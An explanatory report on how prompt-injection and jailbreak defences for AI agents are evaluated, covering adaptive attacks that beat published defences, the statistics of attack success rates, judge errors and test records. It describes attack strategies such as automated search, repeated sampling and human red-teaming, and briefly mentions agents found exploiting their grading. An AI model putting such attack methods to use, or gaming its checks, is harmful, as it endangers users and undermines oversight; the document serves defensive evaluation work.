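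The study defines three levels of access. An attacker may have the model's complete internals, may be able to query it and see its probability scores, or may see only its final output. At every level, the attacker has plenty of computing power, because the researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, however much computation that took. For each defence, they chose whichever of four kinds of attack seemed most likely to work: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search or human red-teaming. They used gradients against only one defence, so the results depend little on access to a model's internals.

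Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of the defences. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model retrained to resist injections, succeeded 2% of the time with AgentDojo's static attacks and 96% with adaptive ones. MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for suspicious similarities between the two runs, failed 76% of the time against a search that used no information about it, and 95% when the attack drew on exact knowledge of how it worked. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because their automated attackers sometimes scored highly without achieving the goal.

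The table shows some results from the search attack, which had up to 800 queries per scenario on a subset of AgentDojo. Spotlighting is a defence that marks which parts of the prompt to trust.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
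| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any of the defences helped. Results from the search attack suggest that Spotlighting and PIGuard did help there, though neither came close to making the agent safe. This evidence is limited because the researchers ran the search once per scenario and report that results vary a lot between runs. PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, but it also blocked much legitimate content. With PIGuard on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

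More than 500 people took part in a separate contest for $20,000 in prizes. The contestants and the search attack attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, since up to several hundred worked on each scenario. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

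Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences. They mostly followed each original paper's evaluation, so the benchmarks differ, and so do the attacks. The figures show, however, that the original evaluations were too weak to support the claims based on them. Ma and colleagues object that people often helped to generate the attacks, which makes the study hard to reproduce or scale up. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to apply the same test to a new defence, but it matters less as an objection to the findings, because confirmed attacks refute a claim of robustness however people found them.

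### Measurements by other teams

The US government had published a similar result nine months earlier. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, reports that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known AgentDojo attacks much better than its predecessor, and that the strongest of them worked 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time.

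The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. In a separate test of five attacker goals, CAISI tried each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. This increase came from chance variation between runs rather than adaptation, so it shouldn't be attributed to a cleverer attacker.

In 2026, He and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defences and an undefended model, recording the success rate of the best attack in each case. On the small model Qwen3-4B, this rate averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. However, to save money, they ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, compared with 420 for the static attacks. They chose those 40 because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them, which could explain some of the increase.

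Their other results suggest that adaptation accounts for much of it. Averaged over all the attacks, the undefended Qwen model failed 33.3% of the time against static attacks and 32.1% against adaptive ones, so the adaptive attacks had no general advantage even on the cases picked for vulnerability. With PIGuard on, the rates were 3.3% and 33.8%, so adaptation eliminated the filter's entire benefit. The Llama model shows the same pattern, with rates of 13.5% and 14.2% undefended and 2.5% and 18.8% with PIGuard.

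### Checks outside the model

Some defences use ordinary program code to limit what the agent can do or say after reading hostile text, rather than trying to recognise the text as hostile. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared one such defence with several that depend on the model in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and tested nine configurations, including one with no defence, against an automated attacker that learned from every response and made ten attempts per round.

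Every configuration leaked something except the two with an output filter, code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. These two had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks across repeated runs. One of the others placed security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt. After 25 rounds it had revealed only a fragment of its instructions, so a tester who stopped there would have thought it nearly secure. By round 277 it had leaked its secrets.

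The 15,000 failed attacks are weaker evidence for output filtering than they seem, because the filter and the program that scored the attacks both looked for exact strings. A reply that encoded or reworded a secret could have passed the filter without being scored as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product. Their experiment does show that a code check can reliably stop a model from repeating known secrets word for word, whatever an attacker has persuaded the model to do. The email assistant's maker could use a stricter check, with code that allows messages only to recipients on an approved list, because an attacker can't get round the list by rephrasing an address.

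More elaborate systems track where each piece of data came from, or restrict which tools the agent may use for a given request. Ma and colleagues found that several of these, including CaMeL, Progent and ROPE, withstood their revised attacks much better than the filters did. Four of these researchers also designed ROPE, so independent tests of it would be stronger evidence. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five models. Nasr and colleagues left out designs like CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text, because their attacks would have failed automatically in most scenarios. Such designs suit only tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

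These systems have also had little adaptive testing. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that confidence in them rests mainly on static benchmarks, the same kind of evidence that had made the broken defences look strong. When they retested Progent on a small open model, it cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote to get round Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

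An adaptive attacker can always use the static attack, so a lower success rate for the new attack suggests that it was poorly designed. The image work treated a similar result as a warning sign, when a supposedly stronger attack did worse than a weaker one. Narisetty and colleagues call their result a single small data point and note that a more powerful attack remains untested.

### How strong the test attacker should be

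Many products will never face an attacker with unlimited resources. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives every attack within a category the same limited number of queries, on the grounds that real attackers pay for access and risk detection if they keep sending suspicious messages. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* offers some support for this view. Its best automated method succeeded against GPT-5 about 5% of the time, or 30% when allowed four independent attempts. Attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5, so an attacker would have to develop them on GPT-5 itself, where the developer might notice.

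Nasr and colleagues follow the rule in cryptography of assuming that the attacker knows how the system works and has ample computing power. They argue that a defence isn't secure if someone can break it with a day's use of ordinary hardware. Their search attack seldom needed all the queries it was allowed. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the model.

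An attacker with a modest budget could therefore have broken many of these defences, which weakens the objection that the test was unrealistic. But the number of queries was not the attacker's only advantage. The search attack also had access to the agent's output after each attempt and, against filters, to the filter's confidence score. A stranger who emails an assistant usually sees neither. The tests by Ma and colleagues come closer to that situation, since their attacker learned only how often an attack had worked. Their success rates were lower, but for several filters they were still far above those of static attacks.

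A defence that eventually fails can still be useful against attackers who give up early. In one task in the human contest, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, but only 0.4% succeeded when MELON was added, which would stop most casual attackers. Spotlighting didn't help on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 28.8% of submissions succeeded without it and 43.7% with it.

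Testers can measure attacks at several levels of effort. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) proposes showing how the attack success rate changes as the attacker's budget grows, and treats a defence as strong if its failures increase only slightly. The budget can be measured in several ways. *Fair ASR* (2026) gives competing attacks the same number of calls to the target, since attacks tested with the same dataset and judge can still differ in effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the computation used, including that of any model the attacker uses to write attacks.

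The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars a careful attacker would expect to spend before finding a jailbreak that works on a set share of harmful requests. Customers can compare this cost with what a break-in would be worth to an attacker, which they can't do with a success rate. The estimate covers only the attacks in the leaderboard's collection, so it could be far too high if there is a cheaper attack that nobody has added.

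### Matching the test to the claim

Static sets remain useful because they are cheap and repeatable. The maker of the email assistant can run the same attacks several times each on versions 4.1 and 4.2, and if failures rise sharply, something that changed between the versions is very probably the cause. Cost limited even He and colleagues to 40 cases, so few developers could afford a new adaptive test for every release.

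A bad result on a static attack set is informative by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so the defence did almost nothing on that set. A good result is evidence that the assistant resists the particular attacks in the set. This is somewhat useful because unskilled attackers tend to reuse what has worked before, which is partly why Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one layer of defence.

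To support the claim that the assistant resists people who study it, the maker needs an adaptive test with a stated threat model, and evidence that the same attackers can break the assistant when its defences are turned off.

*RAISED* (2026), which presents a new way of training agents to resist injections, is unusually careful to claim only that its defence resists static attacks. Its researchers also tried an adaptive attack using PISmith, but the tool received no signal that it could use to improve its attempts, so they did not count its failure as evidence of robustness.

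## What an attack success rate measures

Static and adaptive tests both usually produce an attack success rate. If the maker of the email assistant reports a rate of 2%, that number describes only the attacks in one test. Customers care about the attacks that strangers will send next month, so they have to treat the 2% as an estimate, as a pollster does with results from a sample of voters. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of success rates are unsound because the researchers never worked out what they were estimating.

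### The quantity behind the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues call the unknown quantity the attack success probability. It depends on the three parts of the threat model: the goals attackers pursue, the conditions they work under and the criterion for success. It also depends on the rule for combining attempts. A tester who sends one email per goal is estimating a different quantity from a tester who sends 50 and counts the goal as met if any of them works, even if everything else is the same.

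Papers usually report "attack success rate" as the share of goals that attackers achieve, rather than the share of attacks that succeed. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives both figures for a test of browser agents, with ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. Against the older Opus 4.5, 6.4% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 18.8% of scenarios. The 6.4% figure is useful for estimating how many hostile web pages will get through, while the 18.8% figure is more relevant to the risk from a single attacker with ten tries. Anthropic also excludes injections that the model never saw, because a model that never reached the hostile page would otherwise appear to have resisted it.

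Even "at least one success" can be ambiguous. Suppose a researcher has ten attack texts, each of which works on a different tenth of the goals. The best single text achieves 10% of the goals, while an attacker who tries all ten achieves 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use the label "Top-1" for the first calculation and others use it for the second.

Their test of a fair comparison has two parts. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the two underlying quantities. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own quantity. A comparison of two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one lacks conceptual coherence. Enrolling more patients would not fix this, since a larger sample only reduces errors due to chance.

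Two attack success rates may not be comparable even if testers followed the same procedure for both. If a developer trains version 4.2 of the email assistant on the benchmark that it used to test version 4.1, the two scores don't measure the same thing. A valid comparison sometimes requires different procedures. For example, to find out whether an assistant is equally secure in English and French, testers need different attack texts for each language but the same definition of success.

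Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar problem. Researchers often report that a model is more vulnerable in one category than in another, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that current practice has no principled way to make the requests in each category equally difficult. A model may appear more vulnerable on hate speech than on adult content only because the hate speech requests were harder to refuse.

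### Counting repeated attempts

If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 98% in 392.

The figure for 392 attempts comes from a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues compared their new jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, GCG, on the model Llama 2 13B. They reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues traced how the team had calculated each number. GCG adds a string of characters to a harmful request and refines it over 500 steps. The team generated one reply to each request, using the final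 string. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The team generated eight replies with each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge assessed only that one.

So GCG had one try per goal, while the new method had 392. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from this comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count GCG as successful on a goal if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps worked.

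They also checked whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. They generated 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests at every setting, using smaller and larger versions of Llama 2. At nearly all settings, about 20% of replies were harmful. But the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none. Over 49 tries, a 2% chance per reply becomes a 63% chance of at least one success.

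Simple repetition may account for much of the apparent success of elaborate jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 tries per request for each method but only one for the unmodified request. The best method reached 88% on Llama 2 7B, and many others stayed below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests 50 times each with highly random sampling, they got at least one harmful reply for 83% of them. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, a new method should at least beat repetition before anyone calls it an advance.

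It is reasonable to count a goal as met if any attempt works, because a thief may need only one email to succeed. But both sides of a comparison must have the same attempt budget, and results at one budget don't show whether the ranking would reverse at another. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM did better with one attempt per goal, but by 15 attempts a simpler method that makes random changes to the text had overtaken it.

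### Why real attempts depart from the formula

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen, using Gray Swan's tool Shade as the attacker. The model ran without safeguards and with extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting. Single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, and Shade achieved 78.6% of its goals when it had 200 attempts at each. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, Shade would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts and essentially 100% long before the 200th.

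The formula also overestimates success in other tests. The table compares its predictions with observed results from a Gray Swan benchmark and Anthropic's browser test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the benchmark results at three budgets.

| Test | Success at one attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted by the formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
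| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | about 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use | 28.0% | 200 | about 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, browser | 6.4% | 10 | 48% | 18.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5, browser | 20.5% | 10 | 90% | 54.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The main reason is probably that some goals are much harder than others. The formula holds for one goal with a fixed *p*, but these predictions use the average *p* across all goals. An attacker quickly achieves the easy goals and then spends the remaining attempts on the hard ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this pattern in data from repeated jailbreak attempts on several leading models, using 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt would fail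 shrank exponentially as attempts increased, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests usually shrank far more slowly, because a few requests had a tiny chance of success on any one attempt. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where attackers succeeded on every request within the attempts allowed, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average.

Feng and colleagues used this to forecast success rates. They assume that the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large *k*, the share of goals still unbroken is then roughly *C* × *k*⁻ᵃ, where *C* is a constant and *a* is smaller when more goals have success probabilities close to zero. If *a* is 0.4, an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts still fails on about 40% of the goals that were unbroken before. With data from 100 attempts per goal, they predicted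 success rates at 1,000 attempts to within two percentage points on average, while a simpler method was off by 12 points. This could save testers a lot of money. However, the forecast assumes that later attempts come from the same process as earlier ones, which isn't true if the attacker learns along the way.

An adaptive attacker's chance changes from one attempt to the next. Let *p*ⱼ be the probability that attempt *j* succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then

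1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ).

Later values of *p*ⱼ rise if Shade learns from its failures and fall if it keeps rewording one unsuccessful trick. Shade refines its attacks, so Anthropic's figure for 200 attempts reflects both that learning and the uneven difficulty of the goals. The two published rates aren't enough to separate these effects, but a tester could separate them by also running 200 attempts without giving Shade the results.

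The two rates also don't determine the success rate for numbers of attempts in between. All of Anthropic's 200-attempt figures for computer use are multiples of one fourteenth, so the test probably had 14 goals, of which Shade achieved 11. If Shade succeeded in 23% of attempts at each of those 11 goals and never at the other three, both published rates would result, and an attacker with ten attempts would achieve about 73% of the goals. But if Shade always succeeded at two goals, succeeded in 5.5% of attempts at each of nine others and never succeeded at the remaining three, the published rates would be the same, and an attacker with ten attempts would achieve only about 42%. A customer whose attackers are likely to give up after ten attempts would need the success rate for ten attempts.

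With only 14 goals, chance can also affect the results substantially. Eleven successes out of 14, or 78.6%, are compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 95%. At one attempt, the success rate was 17.8% against Opus 4.6 and 28.0% against Opus 4.5, but at 200 attempts it was 78.6% against both. The newer model may offer little extra protection against persistent attackers, or the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Turning on the safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate for Opus 4.6 to 57.1%, a difference of only three goals.

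Anthropic says that success rates would probably be lower in real use, because Shade was optimised against Claude and the test scenarios were simplified so that the agent could always find the injection. Test conditions do affect the success rate. In the coding test in the same system card, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6, even with 200 attempts per goal.

### Unsuitable goals and mistaken judges

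A comparison can use the same budget on both sides and still fail because the test measures the wrong thing. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks worked especially well on requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one, be borderline for seven and be plainly allowed for two. Several were only questions about whether the model could do something forbidden. A model that answers such questions gets a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong.

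Judges also make mistakes. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Let *α* be the true probability that an attack succeeds. Real successes that the judge recognises contribute TPR × *α* to the reported rate. Failed attacks make up the remaining 1 − *α*, and those that the judge miscounts contribute FPR × (1 − *α*). The average rate that testers would report over many repetitions of the test is therefore

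E(ASR) = TPR·*α* + FPR·(1 − *α*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, each of which fails on exactly half the attacks. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the expected measured attack success rate is 0.60 for the first system and 0.46 for the second. It follows that the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first system's replies, but recognises 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second's. A customer would conclude that the second system was more secure, and more trials would make the false difference look more certain.

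The problem also occurs in real evaluations. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from another team that scored the same jailbreak with two judges. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the models' ranking. That team also noticed that both kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe reply for harmful output.

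If testers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true probability:

*α* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For both systems in the example, this gives 0.5. To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of replies from each system and each attack method, since a judge may score some methods' output less accurately than others'. The correction matters most for secure systems. Suppose the true success probability is 0.5%, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes but counts 1% of failures as successes. The expected reported rate is then about 1.4%, and more than two-thirds of the reported successes are false.

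False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. With 200 tries per goal, a judge that independently flags 1% of harmless replies would report success on 87% of goals for a system that never fails. Some jailbreak methods generate up to 10,000 replies per request. A judge that wrongly flagged just one harmless reply in 1,000 would report about ten false successes for each request.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges against 6,642 human labels, using replies that five attack methods had drawn from four open models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. To save labelling effort, the researchers included only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that judges handle easily, so the judges' accuracy on all replies would be much higher. The result is still worrying because testers count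 flagged replies as successes. The researchers also found that methods that generate many replies per request gained more from false positives than other methods did.

They recommend counting a goal as met only after several flagged replies, and multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. The multiplication removes false positives but doesn't add the successes that the judge missed, so the corrected rate can be too low.

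Many agent tests use a program to check whether an attack succeeded, which avoids much of this problem. These checks rarely report a success that did not happen, but they can miss a real one, as Deep and colleagues' exact-string check could have.

### When no attack succeeds

A tester who sees no successes can still estimate how high the true rate might be. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

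*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

If the true rate were higher than this bound, a test with no successes would happen less than 5% of the time.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes an evaluation by an outside company, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 injection attempts against Anthropic's coding agent succeeded. If the 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.4%. But Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the testers used 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. If repeating a scenario always gives the same result, the evidence amounts to 72 independent trials, and the bound is about 4%. The right figure probably lies between the two, since models vary from run to run but a scenario's design affects all ten of its runs.

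The repeats help show whether a particular scenario is safe, but ten runs are too few to settle it. Ten failed attacks in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% in that scenario. Even when the upper bound on the success rate per attempt is low, a persistent attacker can have a good chance of succeeding. At a true rate of 0.4%, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

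Both bounds apply only to attacks of the kind that the testers sampled. The testers withheld their scenarios from Anthropic, but that doesn't make the sample representative of everything an attacker might invent. A researcher named Rehberger later reported a chain of attacks on the same product that worked in three of five runs. That result is compatible with a bound of 0.4% or 4%, because Rehberger's attack was not drawn from the population that the bound describes.

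The sampling problem is larger in Irarrázaval's public email challenge, which began in February 2026. If its 6,000 failed emails are treated as independent trials, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.05%. Counting the 2,000 people instead may be more realistic, since one person's emails tend to resemble each other, and it gives a bound of 0.15%. Counting only the roughly 500 emails that arrived before the assistant identified a possible security exercise raises the bound to 0.6%, and even those emails were not fully independent.

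Some of the emails hardly tested the assistant. Irarrázaval's account of the first three days, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), reports that after a few hundred attacks the assistant began to skip emails as obvious injection attempts and needed several restarts. One sender had submitted 20 variations in four minutes. If the assistant dismissed an email without reading it properly, that email's failure is weak evidence that the assistant would not have obeyed it. For a similar reason, Anthropic's browser test excluded injections that the model never saw.

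The contest's rules also limited participants to attacking by email, and anyone who automated mass-sending risked a ban, according to the challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026). The prize eventually reached $1,000, which is little incentive for someone with a valuable unpublished technique to reveal it. Irarrázaval thought that a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. The contest included almost no such extended exchanges, so none of these bounds covers them.

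### Security and usefulness

An email assistant that ignores all its mail has an attack success rate of zero under any threat model, but it is useless. A less extreme version of the same defence can be hard to recognise from a security score. For example, a filter might block every email whose suspiciousness rating is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold can block more attacks but also more legitimate mail, so the filter's maker can obtain almost any attack success rate by choosing how much useful work to give up.

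For this reason, testers need to report how well the system performs its ordinary tasks with the same settings. For example, someone who saw only Nasr and colleagues' security figures for PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro would think the filter was a modest improvement. Most customers would probably reject it if they learned that it also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks completed.

Irarrázaval's challenge did not measure how useful the assistant was. When someone emailed it a screenshot and congratulated it on its popularity, the assistant thanked the sender but warned that the congratulations might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. That suspicion was reasonable during a contest but could be tiresome in an ordinary office. The contest included no normal workload, so nobody knows how much useful mail the assistant would have mishandled while protecting the secrets.

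*CodeIPI* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's injection test for coding agents, includes ten harmless samples alongside 35 that contain attacks. It reports no false alarms in any run of any model. The harmless samples would expose an agent that treats everything as an attack. But by the same calculation used for zero successful attacks, an agent that handles all ten correctly could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 26%. To show that the rate was below 1%, a developer would need about 300 harmless samples with no false alarms.

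A test should include a large sample of harmless material because an agent in normal use sees far more of it than hostile material. If the email assistant handles 100 legitimate messages a day, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate blocks about one a day, and the user may soon turn it off. When Anthropic updated the safeguards for its browser products, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in three of 389 scenarios, up from one with the older safeguards, but false alarms in real traffic fell by a factor of 15. A difference of two scenarios could easily be chance, so the update probably made the product much less intrusive with little or no loss of security.

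## The records that let others check a result

A reader who sees only an attack success rate has to trust whoever produced it. If the maker of the email assistant reports a rate of 2%, an outsider can't tell whether the judge missed some leaks, whether the tester used a stricter filter than customers get, or which version of the assistant was tested. Outsiders can check these details only if the maker keeps and releases test artefacts, which are records of a test that others can inspect or rerun.

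| Record | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|
| Attack inputs | Near-copies that inflate the count, attacks too weak to threaten any system, "harmful" requests that are harmless |
| Full transcripts, including failed attempts | Hostile text that never reached the model, broken tools, verdicts that don't match what happened |
| Judge instructions and error rates | A poor definition of success, or a judge that is harsher on one system than on another |
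| Code for running and scoring the test | Bugs, and unstated rules for combining attempts |
| Sampling settings and number of attempts | Comparisons between one try and hundreds |
| Safeguard configuration | A score for a better-protected product than the one on sale |
| Dates and exact versions | A score for a model or a test that has since changed |

Full transcripts are probably the most useful of these records, because a reader can judge them again without running anything. CAISI built a tool that uses a language model to search the logs of its own agent evaluations, and found several cases in which an agent had come across the solution or exploited the grading. It had collected the logs for other purposes, and could look for cheating only because it had kept them. In a security test, a similar search could find runs in which the assistant appeared to resist a hostile email but had failed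 to open it.

### Missing definitions and missing code

Many published results lack even basic records. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed jailbreak research and found that papers frequently define the attack success rate ambiguously and often leave its calculation out of the released code. A reader who has every attack may still not know whether a 40% success rate refers to attempts or goals.

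They add that such problems are often impossible to fix afterwards unless the original team logged its data in great detail. For their own case study, they had to run new experiments because existing logs weren't enough. Suppose the email assistant's maker sends 50 emails for each goal and records only whether any of them worked. Nobody can later calculate the success rate for one email or for ten. If the log had a line for each email, a reader could calculate the rates for one, ten and 50 emails.

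*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 papers on language models and security, published at leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, for nine common pitfalls. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and then discussed their differences. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found. Some pitfalls are hard to avoid, such as possible overlap between a test and a commercial model's undisclosed training data, so a pitfall isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness.

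One easily avoided pitfall is giving too little information to identify the exact model used, as more than a fifth of the papers did. Evertz and colleagues found in experiments that resistance to jailbreaks differed between snapshots, the dated versions of a model. It also changed with quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. They recommend reporting the exact snapshot or the date of access and, for open models, the level of quantisation.

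### JailbreakBench's archive

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) set out to fix this problem for jailbreaks with *JailbreakBench*, a benchmark of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. Anyone who submits an attack has to hand over its artefacts, and the public archive contains the prompts, the model's replies, the judge's verdicts, the attack's settings and the number of queries it made. The standard test uses four named models, with the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) set to zero.

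To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. Llama-3-70B matched the majority verdict 90.7% of the time and GPT-4 90.3%. The team chose Llama because anyone can download it and keep an unchanged copy, whereas OpenAI could alter GPT-4. Submitted attacks may not use this judge, because attackers could learn to exploit its mistakes. The project also released the experts' individual labels, according to the *jailbreakbench* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

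These records let a reader check the judge as well as the attacks. The judge, Llama-3-70B, wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless replies in the 300 examples. At that rate, an attack that failed on all 100 requests should still have been credited with about a dozen successes, but one attack on Llama 2 was credited with none. This is probably because the 300 examples include 100 harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, while Llama 2 mostly gave plain refusals. The published error rate therefore can't be used directly to correct the benchmark's scores.

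The archive also helps readers investigate conflicting results. The jailbreak method GCG succeeded on only 3% of requests to Llama 2, a lower rate than earlier papers had reported. Chao and colleagues think this is mainly because their requests are harder and their judge is more conservative. Anyone who doubts this can run a more lenient judge on the same replies and see how much of the difference disappears.

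JailbreakBench has changed little since its first year. Ecosyste.ms lists version 1.0.0, from June 2024, as the latest release, and when it checked in August 2025, the most recent change to the code was from April. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives March 26, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0125-preview, one of the benchmark's four standard models. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* also includes the benchmark's version of GPT-3.5. Researchers can still download the two open models and repeat those tests. For the GPT models, they can judge the saved replies again but can't generate new ones.

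### AgentDojo's code

AgentDojo's code is public too, including its tasks, tools and scoring programs. Its release notes, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo*, list many fixes. One release fixed a check that sometimes recorded an attack as failed even though the agent had done what the attacker wanted, an error that makes agents look more secure than they are. Another fixed several scoring bugs that a user had spotted. In a private benchmark, errors like the first could go unnoticed for years.

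Each repair also changes the test slightly, so a score means little without the benchmark's version number. The UK AI Security Institute maintains a version of the benchmark that runs in its own testing software, and its *AgentDojo* page gives results from both versions. The same attack on the same snapshot of GPT-4o succeeded 47.7% of the time in the original and 31.4% in the institute's version. The gap is too large to be chance, since the institute puts the uncertainty in its figure at 1.5 points. GPT-4o completed almost the same share of ordinary tasks in both versions when it wasn't under attack, and attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at similar rates, 7.3% and 8.5%.

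The institute lists some differences that could be responsible. It keeps all tasks at version 1.2.1, and its own software runs the agent and handles the tool calls. The published averages don't show which of these matters, or whether something else does. If a developer tested a useless defence on GPT-4o in the institute's version and compared the result with the original score, the defence would seem to stop a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

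Comparing transcripts from the two versions could help locate the cause. Invariant Labs, a company that worked on AgentDojo, noticed there was no standard way to explore such transcripts and launched a public repository for browsing them. The Stanford AIMS Lab also publishes transcripts and verdicts for individual AgentDojo test cases.

### Why tests of hosted models can't be repeated exactly

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Testers reach it over the internet and can't keep a copy, so the provider decides how long others can rerun a test. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview model. It plans to shut down GPT-5 Mini on December 11, 2026, 14 months after Nasr and colleagues published their attacks on it. GPT-4o Mini, which Ma and colleagues used to test the PIGuard filter,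 is due to follow in January 2027. Some customers may arrange continued access, but most researchers will have to rely on saved records.

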